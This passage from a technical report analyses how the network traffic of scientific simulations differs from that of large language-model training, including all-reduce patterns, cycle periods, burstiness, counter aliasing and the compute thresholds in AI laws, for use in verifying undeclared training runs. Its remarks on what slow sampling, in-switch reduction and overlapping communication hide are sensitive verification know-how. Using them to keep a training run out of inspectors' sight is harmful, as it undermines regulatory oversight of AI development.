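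Sub-steps don't always cause frequent messages. *Oceananigans.jl* (2023) describes an ocean model for GPUs that takes 10 to 30 sub-steps per full time step and makes the halo as many cells deep as there are sub-steps. This lets each rank repeat some of its neighbours' calculations and exchange data only once per full step.

E3SM's atmosphere model, like POP, treats part of the motion implicitly, but it doesn't need global sums to do so. Its implicit equations describe fast vertical motion and link only the levels within one column of air. All the levels of a column are on the same rank, so the rank can solve the equations without exchanging messages. In its default form, E3SM therefore has no global solver in either the atmosphere or the ocean, though the atmosphere model still computes global totals occasionally, for example to correct its energy budget. The UK Met Office's LFRic does need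 a global solver, because its implicit equations also link neighbouring columns.

### Lattice solvers

Lattice quantum chromodynamics uses conjugate gradients and related methods much more intensively. The matrix that describes a quark's motion doesn't have the symmetry that conjugate gradients requires, so a common approach is to multiply it by its adjoint (its conjugate transpose). Each iteration then applies both the matrix and its adjoint.

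For the block of 32⁴ points used earlier, two matrix applications take an estimated 1.4 milliseconds and send about 25 megabytes of halo data. On 64 accelerators, two all-reduces at the speed that Ekmekçibaşı and colleagues measured would add 0.09 milliseconds. Dividing the same lattice among 1,024 accelerators leaves only 16⁴ points in each block and reduces the matrix work to about 0.09 milliseconds. The two all-reduces then need ten rounds each instead of six and take about 0.15 milliseconds, so they may have contributed to the loss of efficiency in the HiRep tests beyond 128 accelerators.

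Multigrid solvers need fewer iterations on the full lattice because they correct large-scale errors on coarser ones. Making the lattice four times coarser in each direction, twice, reduces the million points on an accelerator to 16. The coarse lattice still needs halo exchanges and often global sums, with almost no computation to overlap with them. Nansamba and colleagues recorded point-to-point messages that averaged only 0.7 to 1.3 kilobytes in a general multigrid code on 8 to 64 processes of a machine with AMD accelerators.

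### The Mira survey

The best evidence of how common these reductions are comes from Mira, an older IBM Blue Gene/Q machine with 786,432 processor cores and no GPUs. Chunduri, Parker and colleagues studied it in *Characterization of MPI Usage on a Production Supercomputer*, a 2018 conference paper. A small logging tool recorded how often each program called each MPI function, how many bytes it passed and how long the calls took.

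After small projects and little-used programs were removed, the logs from Mira covered 86,490 jobs run in 2016 and 2017. These jobs came from 64 programs and accounted for 23% of the machine's core-hours. The analysis also included 34,012 jobs on Cetus, a smaller development machine. The filtering left 110 programs on Mira, with or without logs, and 18 of them were for lattice quantum chromodynamics, more than for any other field.

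About half the jobs on Mira spent at least 30% of their time in MPI. Collectives accounted for 66% of all MPI time, and all-reduce alone took 19.4%, more than any other collective. The sizes varied more than the solver examples suggest:

- About 40% of jobs had an average reduction size of at most 256 bytes.
- About 70% stayed at or below 16 kilobytes.
- Nearly 20% used all-reduces of 512 kilobytes or more.

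On Cetus, about 85% of jobs used reductions of at most 256 bytes. Groves and colleagues report a similar range for a collection of scientific benchmarks, whose all-reduces commonly combined 8 bytes to 8 kibibytes.

The time figures for Mira don't carry over directly to current machines. They include time that ranks spent waiting for slower ones, which the tool couldn't separate from communication. Blue Gene/Q also had hardware support for collectives, so the same sums might take a larger share of the time on an ordinary network.

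There seems to be no comparable survey of a GPU supercomputer. The measurements by Nansamba and colleagues on AMD accelerators cover only two codes and do not include all-reduce sizes. The solver tests on H100s show that reductions can still take substantial time on GPUs, but they do not measure what fraction of jobs depend on them.

### Trees and switches

The reduction algorithm determines which ranks an observer sees exchanging messages. A ring suits large arrays, but with 1,024 ranks it needs 2 × 1,023 = 2,046 rounds. At 1 microsecond per round, an 8-byte sum would take about 2 milliseconds with a ring, compared with 10 microseconds with pairwise swaps.

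Pairwise swaps connect each rank to ten others, whose rank numbers differ from its own by 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512. Most of these are not its neighbours in the simulated space, so sufficiently detailed flow records would show tiny messages to distant ranks as well as the large ones to halo partners. Libraries often combine the values within each server first, so only one rank per server exchanges them over the network.

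Trees also need few rounds, because the number of levels grows with log P. NVIDIA's library can use a pair of trees for gradients, with each tree handling half the array. A rank with two children in one tree sends that tree's half to each child and to its parent, and sends the other half to its parent in the second tree. In total it sends twice the size of the array, nearly the same as in a ring, so an observer would see different communication partners but almost the same volume.

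Some network switches can do the addition. NVIDIA calls its version for InfiniBand networks SHARP. Each rank sends its data to a switch, which adds up what it receives and passes one partial sum to the next switch. The total then travels back down to the ranks. With this method, each rank sends one message instead of ten for an 8-byte sum, and sends the data in a large array once instead of nearly twice.

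In the Llama 3 run, this would also change the balance between sending and receiving. In a ring, an accelerator sends as much as it receives. If the switches summed the gradients and copied the updated weights to all ranks, each accelerator would send about 12.6 gigabytes of gradients and receive 0.1 gigabytes back, then send 0.05 gigabytes of weights and receive 6.3. These figures are estimates. The accelerators would also exchange this data with switches rather than with one another, which would make it harder to tell from flow records which accelerators belong to the same data-parallel group.

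### Simulations that sum large arrays

Nearly a fifth of the jobs on Mira used large all-reduces, but Chunduri and colleagues don't name the programs. The sizes are averages over all calls in a job, so some of these jobs may have combined large arrays only rarely. For example, a single reduction of 1 gigabyte among 1,900 reductions of 8 bytes gives an average above 512 kilobytes.

Quantum chemistry, which accounted for nine of the 110 programs, is a plausible source of regular large reductions. A common method treats each electron as moving in the average field of the others. That field depends on where the electrons are, so the program guesses their distribution, computes a matrix that describes the field, derives a new distribution from the matrix and repeats until the old and new distributions agree. In some programs, each rank computes some of the contributions to the whole matrix, and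 an all-reduce adds them up.

This closely resembles data-parallel training, where every rank also computes contributions to a full-sized array from its share of the work. The program builds the electrons' wave functions from basis functions. With 5,657 basis functions, the matrix has about 32 million entries, which take 256 megabytes at 8 bytes each. The gradients of Avesani and colleagues' GPT-2-like model take the same amount. If both jobs use a ring over the same number of ranks, the all-reduce sends the same amount of data to the same number of partners.

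A matrix would need about 40,000 rows to match the 12.7 gigabytes of the Llama 3 example. Programs usually divide a matrix that large among the ranks instead of giving each a full copy, which replaces much of the all-reduce with other traffic. The chemistry calculation tends to converge after tens of rounds. The program may then move the atoms and start again, so the large reductions may come in groups, whereas those in training come at a steadier pace.

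### Small sums in training

Training also uses tiny all-reduces. Many programs limit the size of each weight update by scaling down all the gradients if their norm, the square root of the sum of all squared gradient values, is too large. After the reduce-scatter, each rank adds up the squares of the values it holds, and an all-reduce of one number, typically 4 bytes, gives the total. The ranks have to wait for this total before they update the weights, much as they wait for the dot products that control the step length in conjugate gradients.

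Other small reductions average the error over the batch for the training log or check whether any rank has produced an invalid number. In a flow record, one of these sums would look the same as one from a solver. But a training step usually needs only a few of them across the whole job, whereas the solver on 64 accelerators would complete about 41,000 in the 6.2 seconds that a Llama 3 step takes.

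## Periods, bursts and what slow sampling hides

A whole job combines the exchanges described so far, each of which recurs at its own rate. *HyGra* (2026), which presents a simulator for training networks, describes how bandwidth rises gradually in a pipelined training step as micro-batches enter the pipeline and more accelerators have activations to pass on. Messages then follow one another steadily until the pipeline empties and the accelerators exchange any gradients and weights they haven't yet sent. A molecular simulation completes its whole sequence of exchanges within a fraction of a millisecond.

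Training traffic repeats closely. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) analysed a trace from a language model with 18 billion weights on 256 accelerators. The trace contained 65,870 cases of overlapping flows but only 1,488 distinct patterns. Simulations can be just as regular, so the length of the cycle is a better clue than regularity for telling the two apart.

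### How long each cycle takes

The GROMACS figures from Doijade and colleagues give a period of 0.1 to 0.24 milliseconds for molecular dynamics. For a lattice solver, the earlier estimates add up to 1.5 milliseconds per iteration on 64 accelerators (1.4 for the matrix and 0.09 for the global sums) and 0.24 milliseconds on 1,024.

Solver iterations can take much longer for other problems. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a Japanese cluster of 800 H100 accelerators. In one benchmark, 784 of them ran a preconditioned conjugate gradient solver on a system with 55.9 billion unknowns and 1.51 trillion non-zero matrix entries, at 437 trillion operations per second. If each entry takes about 13 operations per iteration, an iteration lasted about 45 milliseconds.

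Climate modellers usually give intervals in simulated time, so the real period depends on how fast the model runs. *Scaling Storm-Resolving Atmospheric AI Simulation to the Entire Planet* (2026) uses data from SCREAM, a high-resolution version of E3SM's atmosphere model. SCREAM's main step covers 75 simulated seconds, split into eight dynamics sub-steps of 9.375 seconds. *Kilometer-Level Coupled Modeling Using 40 Million Cores* (2024) reports that E3SM's dynamics code alone reached 0.97 simulated years per day, or 354 times real time. If that speed applies to SCREAM's grid, a sub-step takes 26 milliseconds. At 100 times real time, the speed assumed earlier for the E3SM atmosphere, a sub-step takes 94 milliseconds.

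Konishi and colleagues also ran a training benchmark with a model of 175 billion weights. On 256 accelerators, a step covered 1,024 sequences and each accelerator processed 708 tokens per second. Assuming 2,048 tokens per sequence, a step took

1,024 × 2,048 / (256 × 708) = 11.6 seconds.

Step times work out to 8.1 seconds on 512 accelerators and 8.6 seconds on 768. Each copy of the model processed 64 to 128 micro-batches per step, or one every 0.08 to 0.13 seconds. In the Llama 3 example, 16 micro-batches took 6.2 seconds, or about 0.4 seconds each.

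Research on power grids gives similar figures, because a cluster's power draw follows the same cycle. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) lists training steps of 1 to 10 seconds, and *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) cites grid disturbances near one cycle per second. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) says that the busy part of a training cycle may also contain faster fluctuations, at 5 to 30 per second. These fluctuations have periods of 33 to 200 milliseconds, so micro-batches may be one cause.

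| Cycle | Period | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular dynamics time step | 0.1–0.24 ms | Measurements by Doijade and colleagues |
| Lattice solver iteration | 0.24–1.5 ms | Estimates for 1,024 and 64 accelerators |
| Climate dynamics sub-step | 26–94 ms | 9.375 simulated seconds at 354 and 100 times real time |
| Pipeline micro-batch | 0.08–0.4 s | Step time divided by micro-batches per copy |
| Training step | 1–12 s | Grid studies, and tokens per step divided by throughput |

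A training step therefore lasts at least ten times as long as the basic cycle of any of these simulations, and up to about 100,000 times as long as a molecular dynamics step.

### Slower cycles in simulations

Simulations also do some work less often than once per basic cycle. *In-situ data extraction for pathway analysis* (2024) explains that E3SM's atmosphere model consists of dynamics, which computes the motion of the air, and physics, which approximates processes the grid can't resolve, such as clouds and radiation. Many models run the physics less often than the dynamics. *Productive Performance Engineering for Weather and Climate Modeling with Python* (2022) describes three nested levels of steps in FV3, an American weather model, with the physics in the outermost level. FV3 ran at 19 times real time on a 3.3-kilometre grid, using 384 servers with ordinary processors. At that speed,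 a main step of 75 simulated seconds, like SCREAM's, would take 4 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds at 354 times real time.

Radiation takes a lot of computation, so models often update it at still longer intervals. *The ARP-GEM1 Global Atmosphere Model. Part II* (2024) describes a model with a 55-kilometre grid that updates radiation every two simulated hours and completes a simulated year in 19 minutes. That is 4,380 updates, or one every 0.26 seconds of real time. Computing radiation requires hardly any messages, so each update would appear as a longer pause in network traffic.

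In molecular dynamics, GROMACS lets the accelerators run for tens to hundreds of time steps before they have to synchronise with the host processor. Some steps take longer because the program writes output or runs part of an algorithm on the host. If it saves the atoms' positions every 10 to 100 picoseconds of simulated time, a plausible choice, it writes them every 5,000 to 50,000 steps, or every 1 to 10 seconds at 0.2 milliseconds per step.

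A lattice simulation produces a series of field configurations. To get from one to the next, it usually follows a trajectory of many small steps and solves linear systems along the way. At 1.5 milliseconds per iteration, a solve with an assumed 1,000 iterations lasts 1.5 seconds, and a trajectory with an assumed 40 such solves takes at least a minute.

| Slow cycle | Estimated period | Between 0.1 and 10 s? |
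|---|---|---|
| Molecular dynamics: new neighbour lists and reassignment of atoms, every 200 steps | 48 ms | No |
| Molecular dynamics: output every 10–100 simulated picoseconds | 1–10 s | Yes |
| Climate: main step of 75 simulated seconds | 0.2–4 s | Yes |
| Climate: radiation on a 55-kilometre grid | 0.26 s | Yes |
| Climate: ocean and atmosphere coupling every 30 simulated minutes (assumed), at 1,000–2,000 times real time | 0.9–1.8 s | Yes |
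| Climate: SCREAM output every 10 simulated minutes | 1.7–6 s | Yes |
| Lattice: one solve | 1.5 s | Yes |
| Lattice: one trajectory | 1 minute or more | No |
| Checkpoints of the full state | Minutes to hours | No |

These periods depend on the set-up. A SCREAM run described in *Statistical treatment of convolutional neural network super-resolution of inland surface wind* (2022) saved its output every 15 simulated minutes instead of every 10. In LFRic, halving the grid spacing requires halving the time step, according to *Performance and scaling of the LFRic weather and climate model*.

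A simulation can thus easily have a cycle of several seconds, but such slow cycles usually move far less data than a training step does. In the GROMACS run with 20,000 atoms per accelerator, saving all positions takes 240 kilobytes per accelerator, less than the 400 kilobytes that each sends in one time step. A Llama 3 training step, by contrast, moves almost 19 gigabytes of gradients and weights per accelerator. The simulation's output may also bypass the interconnect. On the cluster that Konishi and colleagues describe, each server has separate ports for storage, so a counter on the other ports would register at most a pause.

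Training also has slower cycles. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that a training cluster's power draw falls sharply every few seconds at the end of a step, and every few minutes when the job saves a checkpoint, restarts or stalls. Monitoring can add another cycle. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run on about 6,000 accelerators in which collecting statistics from all ranks took 15 seconds per step. The developers first limited collection to every 100 steps. They then combined many small collectives into larger ones, which cut the time to about 1 second and let them collect every 10 steps. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports avoiding this pause on 4,096 accelerators by having each rank send its statistics to a separate server in the background.

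### Measuring bursts

The peak-to-mean ratio compares the busiest interval in a trace with the average. For an interval of length τ, it is

PtM(τ) = (most bytes sent in any interval of length τ) / (mean rate × τ).

A peak-to-mean ratio is meaningful only when given with the interval over which the peak is measured. The hypothetical training run that sends at 40 gigabytes per second for 2 seconds in every 10 has a mean rate of 8 gigabytes per second. Its ratio is 5 for intervals of up to 2 seconds, 2 for 5 seconds and 1 for 10 seconds. The simulation that sends at the same rate for 2 milliseconds in every 10 also has a ratio of 5, but only for intervals of up to 2 milliseconds, and the ratio falls to 1 at 10 milliseconds.

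Autocorrelation measures how closely a series of readings matches a copy of itself shifted by k readings. If x(t) is a reading and m is the mean,

r(k) = Σ (x(t) − m)(x(t + k) − m) / Σ (x(t) − m)².

The autocorrelation r(k) is 1 when a recording perfectly matches a copy of itself shifted by k seconds. The training run above, sampled once a second, repeatedly produces 40, 40 and then eight zeros. In a long recording, r(5) is −0.25 and r(10) is nearly 1, so the period is 10 seconds.

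*On the Burstiness of Distributed Machine Learning Traffic* reports an early measurement of this kind on a small model. Four hosts without GPUs, connected through one switch, trained ResNet-50, an image classifier whose 25.5 million weights produce 102 megabytes of gradients per training step. In the first experiment, three hosts sent their gradients to the fourth, which combined them. A step took about 2.5 seconds, and each sender averaged 340 megabits per second. A single sender's peak-to-mean ratio exceeded 100 when traffic was measured over intervals shorter than a millisecond, and was still about 60 at 5 milliseconds. The three senders' combined traffic was less bursty because the software let only one of them send at a time. In a second experiment, all four hosts used a ring all-reduce, whose smaller messages brought the ratio below 40 for intervals longer than 3 milliseconds.

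The ratios are high because these hosts spent most of each step computing, which kept their average rate low. The ratio of peak to mean rate cannot exceed the connection's capacity divided by the mean rate. For Llama 3, with a connection of 50 gigabytes per second and an estimated mean of 4.4 gigabytes per second, the limit is about 11. For the E3SM atmosphere example, which sends 0.2 gigabytes per second, the limit would be 250 on the same connection. A climate simulation could therefore be burstier than a large training run.

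There seem to be no comparable millisecond measurements of language-model training, although the equipment exists. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) describes switches that record traffic in microsecond detail and reveal short-lived changes that ordinary polling misses. The newer traces come from slow counters. Konishi and colleagues found peaks of 22.6 and 18.9 gigabytes per second per port in two large jobs, with both directions added together and averaged over about a minute. They note that these averages smooth out bursts shorter than a second and may understate the true peaks.

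Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, fine-tuned two language models on four accelerators in two servers and read the counters every 15 seconds. The traffic between the servers appeared as a flat line at about 2 gigabytes per second, although they expected the real traffic to be a series of spikes near the link's full speed.

### Reading the counters too slowly

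A byte counter shows only the average rate between readings. For a smooth cycle with period T and an interval τ between readings, averaging reduces the swing to the fraction

|sin(πτ/T)| / (πτ/T).

If τ is longer than half of T, what remains of the cycle also appears with the wrong period, which is called aliasing. The apparent frequency is the distance from 1/T to the nearest multiple of 1/τ.

Suppose a molecular simulation takes a step every 0.2 milliseconds and a training run takes one every 6 seconds, with heavy traffic in the first 2 seconds of each training step.

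| Time between readings | Molecular simulation, 0.2 ms | Training run, 6 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 5 cycles per reading: flat | 6,000 readings per cycle: full shape visible |
| 1 s | 5,000 cycles per reading: flat | 6 readings per cycle: rhythm visible |
| 15 s | 75,000 cycles per reading: flat | 2.5 cycles per reading: weak false rhythm of 30 s |

With readings every 15 seconds, the first interval contains three training bursts, or 6 seconds of heavy traffic, and the second contains two, or 4 seconds. If there is no other traffic, the readings alternate between 20% above and 20% below the mean, which looks like a 30-second cycle. Real steps vary in length, which blurs the alternation. If every step took exactly 5 seconds, each reading would cover three complete steps and the line would be flat. With readings once a minute, each covers ten of the 6-second steps, so both jobs become flat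 lines. Even if the steps didn't fit exactly, by the formula at most about 3% of the swing would remain.

Readings taken once a second therefore separate this pair well. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses that rate for a detector based on GPU counters. However, a simulation's slower cycles can remain visible in one-second readings, and some can appear slower than they are.

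For example, the global weather model in *SD3* (2026) has a time step of 90 simulated seconds on its 1.5-kilometre grid. At an assumed 100 times real time, each step takes 0.9 seconds. A counter read once a second would retain about 10% of the swing and show it as a 9-second cycle, which is within the range of training step times. The same happens to fast training runs. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) modelled a run with 0.9 steps per second and found that a power meter read once a second would show a 10-second cycle.

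Very short cycles rarely cause this problem with byte counters, because averaging removes nearly all of the swing. If the molecular simulation's time step took 0.203 milliseconds instead of 0.2, a counter read every millisecond would show a false cycle of about 13.5 milliseconds, but with only 1.5% of the original swing.

Instruments that record a momentary rate lack this protection. If one took a reading every second, traffic from steps lasting 0.20002 milliseconds would appear as a 2-second cycle at full amplitude. This would happen only if the steps were extremely regular. If the length of each step varied independently by 1%, the timing would shift by about 70% of a step over the 5,000 steps between readings, turning the false cycle into noise.

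### What disturbs the rhythm

Real jobs are less regular than these examples. *Exploring Techniques for the Analysis of Spontaneous Asynchronicity in MPI-Parallel Applications* (Afzal, Hager and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of simple parallel programs on two clusters without GPUs, most run for 500,000 cycles. The ranks started in step, but those that competed for memory bandwidth and exchanged data only with neighbours gradually drifted apart. A delay on one rank could also travel from neighbour to neighbour as an "idle wave". In one test with 400 ranks arranged in a ring, drifting made the program about 15% faster, because some ranks communicated while others computed. The ranks stayed in step in a program that calculated π and made little use of memory.

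After such a drift, each network card could still show a regular cycle, but the bursts would no longer coincide, so the total traffic through a switch would look smoother. The drift may be weaker on accelerators, since each has its own memory. Global sums also limit drift by making all ranks wait for one another, and gradient exchange does the same in training. A climate model that relies on halo exchange alone is probably more prone to drift than a lattice solver with two all-reduces per iteration.

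Uneven work lengthens the gaps between bursts. A common measure of load balance is the ranks' average computing time divided by the longest. If three ranks compute for 8 milliseconds and a fourth for 10, the load balance is 0.85 and three ranks wait 2 milliseconds in every cycle. Haldar (2025), in *Trace-based, time-resolved analysis of MPI application performance using standard metrics*, calculated this and related measures for successive time windows of a run. In a test program on 256 ranks, transfer efficiency was near 90% overall but much lower in the final part of the run. Shorter windows revealed brief problems that longer ones averaged out, but windows with fewer than about three communication events per rank gave misleading results.

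In training, one slow accelerator delays all the others. Kimpson and colleagues cite production measurements in which overheating, busy host processors or congested links cut throughput by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. Temperature alone changed throughput by 1–2% over a day. The period of a training run's traffic therefore varies, and an observer who averages over many hours may find a broad band of periods instead of a narrow one.

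Programmers also reduce bursts by overlapping communication with computation, as Meta did in the Llama 3 run. Konishi and colleagues profiled one accelerator in the training benchmark and found that 72% of its communication time overlapped with computation in the run on 256 accelerators and 67% on 512. The redesigned GROMACS halo exchange is meant to have the same effect. Overlapping lowers the traffic's peak-to-mean ratio but doesn't necessarily remove its period.

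Traffic from other jobs can change the timing too. Jiang and colleagues cite a finding that network congestion accounts for over 81% of slowdowns in large training jobs. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) describes congestion-control methods that shift the bursts of competing training jobs so that one sends while another computes. A counter on a shared link would then show steadier traffic than either job produces alone. While Konishi and colleagues were studying a job on 32 servers, another job on six servers used the same switches, and the byte counters couldn't separate the two.

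## How the traffic changes at the scale where AI rules apply

The GROMACS and lattice tests described so far ran on about a thousand accelerators, compared with 16,384 for Llama 3. AI rules mostly concern training runs closer to Llama 3's size. Whether simulations could be mistaken for those runs depends on how large simulations get and how their traffic changes as they grow.

### Thresholds on a training run

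A compute threshold can apply to a training run, based on the number of operations used to train one model, or to a cluster, based on its speed. The main existing laws use the first kind of threshold.

The EU AI Act has the lowest threshold, at 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, which includes amendments up to July 2026, the law presumes that a general-purpose AI model whose training took more than this has "high impact capabilities", which means it counts as posing systemic risk. The Commission can change the number when technical progress requires it.

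California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations (California Department of Technology, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*). New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its amended text, published by the New York State Senate, uses the same threshold. Both laws also count the operations a developer uses for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Llama 3 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold but below the American one.

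There is no federal equivalent. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan), a bill introduced in July 2026, also uses 10²⁶, but as of December Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

A climate simulation couldn't fall under any of these laws, however many operations it took. New York's law, for example, defines a foundation model as one that has learnt from a broad data set, produces general output and can adapt to many tasks. The thresholds still matter here because an inspector looking for an undeclared training run would start with jobs large enough to reach them. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definition every year and consider whether people other than the developer could verify who meets it.

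### Thresholds on a cluster

A cluster threshold depends on what a machine could do, whatever its owner runs on it. The United States briefly had one in Executive Order 14110, signed by President Biden in October 2023. Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* quotes the order's thresholds for both models and clusters. Developers had to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The cluster threshold covered machines in one data centre, networked at over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

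The duty to report a cluster applied to any company, individual or other organisation that had one (Federal Register, 2024), so owners of scientific machines could have had to report them even if they never trained a model. In September 2024, the Department of Commerce proposed a rule to put the order into practice (Mayer Brown, 2024). It would have raised the network speed that triggered reporting to more than 300 gigabits per second and specified that the 10²⁰ operations were "without sparsity". This excluded the doubled speed that chip makers often advertise, which applies only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros in a fixed pattern. The department expected no more than 15 companies to exceed its thresholds.

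President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final. Another order later that month, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, required officials to review everything the government had done under the revoked order.

Scientific machines come close to 10²⁰ operations per second. The speeds in the table are theoretical, calculated by multiplying the number of accelerators in each machine by the manufacturer's peak speed without sparsity. Data Center Dynamics noted that the order didn't specify a numerical precision, and how close a machine comes to 10²⁰ depends on the precision used.

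| Machine | Accelerators | 16-bit operations per second | 8-bit operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier (US) | 37,600 | 0.14 × 10²⁰ | 0.14 × 10²⁰ |
| JUPITER (Germany) | 24,000 | 0.24 × 10²⁰ | 0.47 × 10²⁰ |
| El Capitan (US) | 44,500 | 0.44 × 10²⁰ | 0.87 × 10²⁰ |
| Aurora (US) | 63,700 | 0.53 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²⁰ (integers only) |
| Solstice (US, announced in 2025) | 100,000 | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 4.5 × 10²⁰ |
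| Llama 3 cluster, for comparison | 16,384 | 0.16 × 10²⁰ | 0.32 × 10²⁰ |

Aurora passes the test only with 8-bit integers, which developers seldom use for training. Solstice, planned for Argonne National Laboratory with NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, would pass at either precision. It is meant for both AI and simulation, so a pass would not show which one it was running.

The networking half of the test is also ambiguous for these machines. Each server in Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan has several links of 200 gigabits per second. A single link meets the original threshold of 100, but the machines meet the proposed threshold of 300 only if one adds up the links of a server.

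The Llama 3 cluster falls well short of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster would need about 101,000 H100s to reach that speed in 16-bit arithmetic. At an assumed 40% of its theoretical speed, it would complete 10²⁶ operations in 29 days.

### How long a simulation would need

For a simulation, the time to a run threshold is the threshold divided by the number of operations per second. The largest GROMACS test used 1,152 H100s, each with a single-precision peak of 67 trillion operations per second. At an assumed 30% of that peak, which is probably generous, the whole job performs

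1,152 × 67 trillion × 0.3 = 2.3 × 10¹⁶ operations per second.

The simulation would reach 10²⁵ operations after 4.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or nearly 14 years. If the same accelerators trained a model at the 400 trillion operations per second that Meta achieved on each, they would need about 250 days. The simulation would pass the old threshold for biological sequence models, 10²³ operations, in 50 days.

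Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, is an exascale machine, which means it can perform more than 10¹⁸ double-precision operations per second. Its official speed of 1.35 × 10¹⁸ comes from Linpack, a benchmark that solves one large dense system of linear equations. At that speed, Frontier would take 86 days to perform 10²⁵ operations. But unlike most simulations, Linpack consists almost entirely of arithmetic that suits accelerators well. On HPCG, a benchmark built around conjugate gradients, Frontier reaches about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, or 1% of its Linpack speed.

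Lattice simulations show why the fraction can be so low. The solver discussed earlier spends its time moving data between the accelerator and its memory. Such solvers perform roughly one operation per byte moved, so an H100 using 82% of its memory bandwidth would perform about 2.7 trillion operations per second. That is 4% of the chip's single-precision peak and less than 1% of what an H100 achieved in the Llama 3 run.

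| Job | Operations per second | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice solver on 1,000 H100s | 2.7 × 10¹⁵ | 115 years | 1,150 years |
| Frontier at its HPCG speed | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 23 years | 230 years |
| GROMACS on 1,152 H100s | 2.3 × 10¹⁶ | 14 years | 137 years |
| Frontier at 10% of its Linpack speed | 1.35 × 10¹⁷ | 2.3 years | 23 years |
| Frontier at its Linpack speed | 1.35 × 10¹⁸ | 86 days | 2.3 years |
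| Llama 3 training | 6.6 × 10¹⁸ | 18 days | 6 months |

The lattice and GROMACS rows are estimates from the inputs just given. None of the legal definitions quoted above distinguishes between precisions, so a 64-bit operation in a climate model would count the same as an 8-bit operation in training.

### The largest simulations

Some simulations are as large as a large training run if we count only accelerators. The best-documented cases are mostly entries for the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for work on supercomputers.

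**Climate.** In 2023, E3SM's developers ran SCREAM on 32,768 of Frontier's accelerators with grid points 3.25 kilometres apart. It simulated 1.26 years (460 days) per day. In 2025, a team using the German model ICON simulated atmosphere, ocean and land together at 1.25 kilometres on 20,480 of JUPITER's accelerators, completing 146 simulated days per day. The prize-winning climate project of 2024 was a statistical emulator, which learns patterns from the output of climate models. It performed more arithmetic per second than either simulation, nearly 10¹⁸ operations on 36,100 Frontier accelerators, but most of its work was factorising large dense matrices, much as Linpack does.

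In 2021, a molecular dynamics simulation of 20 billion carbon atoms in LAMMPS ran at 5 × 10¹⁶ operations per second on 27,900 accelerators of Summit, Frontier's predecessor. In 2020, a simulation of more than 100 million copper atoms, with forces from a neural network, used 27,360 of the same accelerators. It reached 9.1 × 10¹⁶ operations per second in double precision and 2.75 × 10¹⁷ with part of the work in 16 bits. At the higher speed, a run would reach 10²⁵ operations in 14 months. The neural network needs far more operations per atom than an ordinary force formula.

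A 2018 lattice calculation of how neutrons decay sustained about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second on a large part of Sierra, a machine with 17,280 accelerators. The work consisted of many separate calculations, each using only a few servers, which a scheduling program packed onto the machine.

**Cosmology** may offer the closest match to a training run, although it is not one of the three kinds of simulation compared here. The Frontier-E simulation used the program CRK-HACC to follow four trillion particles on about 36,000 Frontier accelerators for just over a week. At its peak speed of 5.1 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, it would have performed 3.5 × 10²³ operations in eight days, about a thirtieth of the European threshold.

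Jobs of this size are rare even on machines built for them. *Characterization and Identification of HPC Applications at Leadership Computing Facility* (Liu, Lewis and colleagues) covers all 300,023 jobs that ran on Mira from 2015 to 2019. Only 1% of them used more than half of the machine. Nearly half used the smallest partition, 1/96 of the machine, although the centre gave large jobs priority. Jobs that used the whole machine took 6.2% of its time in 2015 and less than 5% in each later year. The shares may be different on today's GPU machines. If Frontier spent 5% of a year on whole-machine jobs, and all of them ran at Linpack speed, they would total 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fifth of 10²⁵.

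Some large jobs also consist of many small ones, like the neutron calculation. Liu and colleagues found that Mira ran six to ten times as many tasks (single executions of a program) as jobs, and that jobs with several tasks took nearly 40% of the machine's time. Tasks that run side by side need hardly any traffic between them, so an observer who groups accelerators by which ones communicate with each other would see several modest simulations.

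An inspector who counts only accelerators and hours could still mistake a simulation for a large training run. At its measured speed, SCREAM would need 32 days to simulate 40 years of weather. Each accelerator in Frontier has a 16-bit peak of 383 trillion operations per second. If the inspector assumed that the job was training at 40% of this peak, the estimate would be 32,768 × 153 trillion × 2.7 million seconds, or 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold. If SCREAM actually runs at about the HPCG speed, which is an assumption, the true count is around 3 × 10²², some 400 times lower. Operation counts therefore separate simulations from threshold-sized training very well, but an inspector who can't measure the operations has to rely on the traffic.

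### How each pattern scales

An operator who adds ranks to a simulation can either enlarge the problem to match (weak scaling) or keep it the same size (strong scaling).

Halo messages stay the same size under weak scaling, where the work per accelerator is held constant. The two GROMACS runs described earlier come close to this case, with 22,500 atoms per accelerator on 32 accelerators and 20,000 on 1,152. The larger run's estimated mean traffic rate was lower, mainly because its time step was longer.

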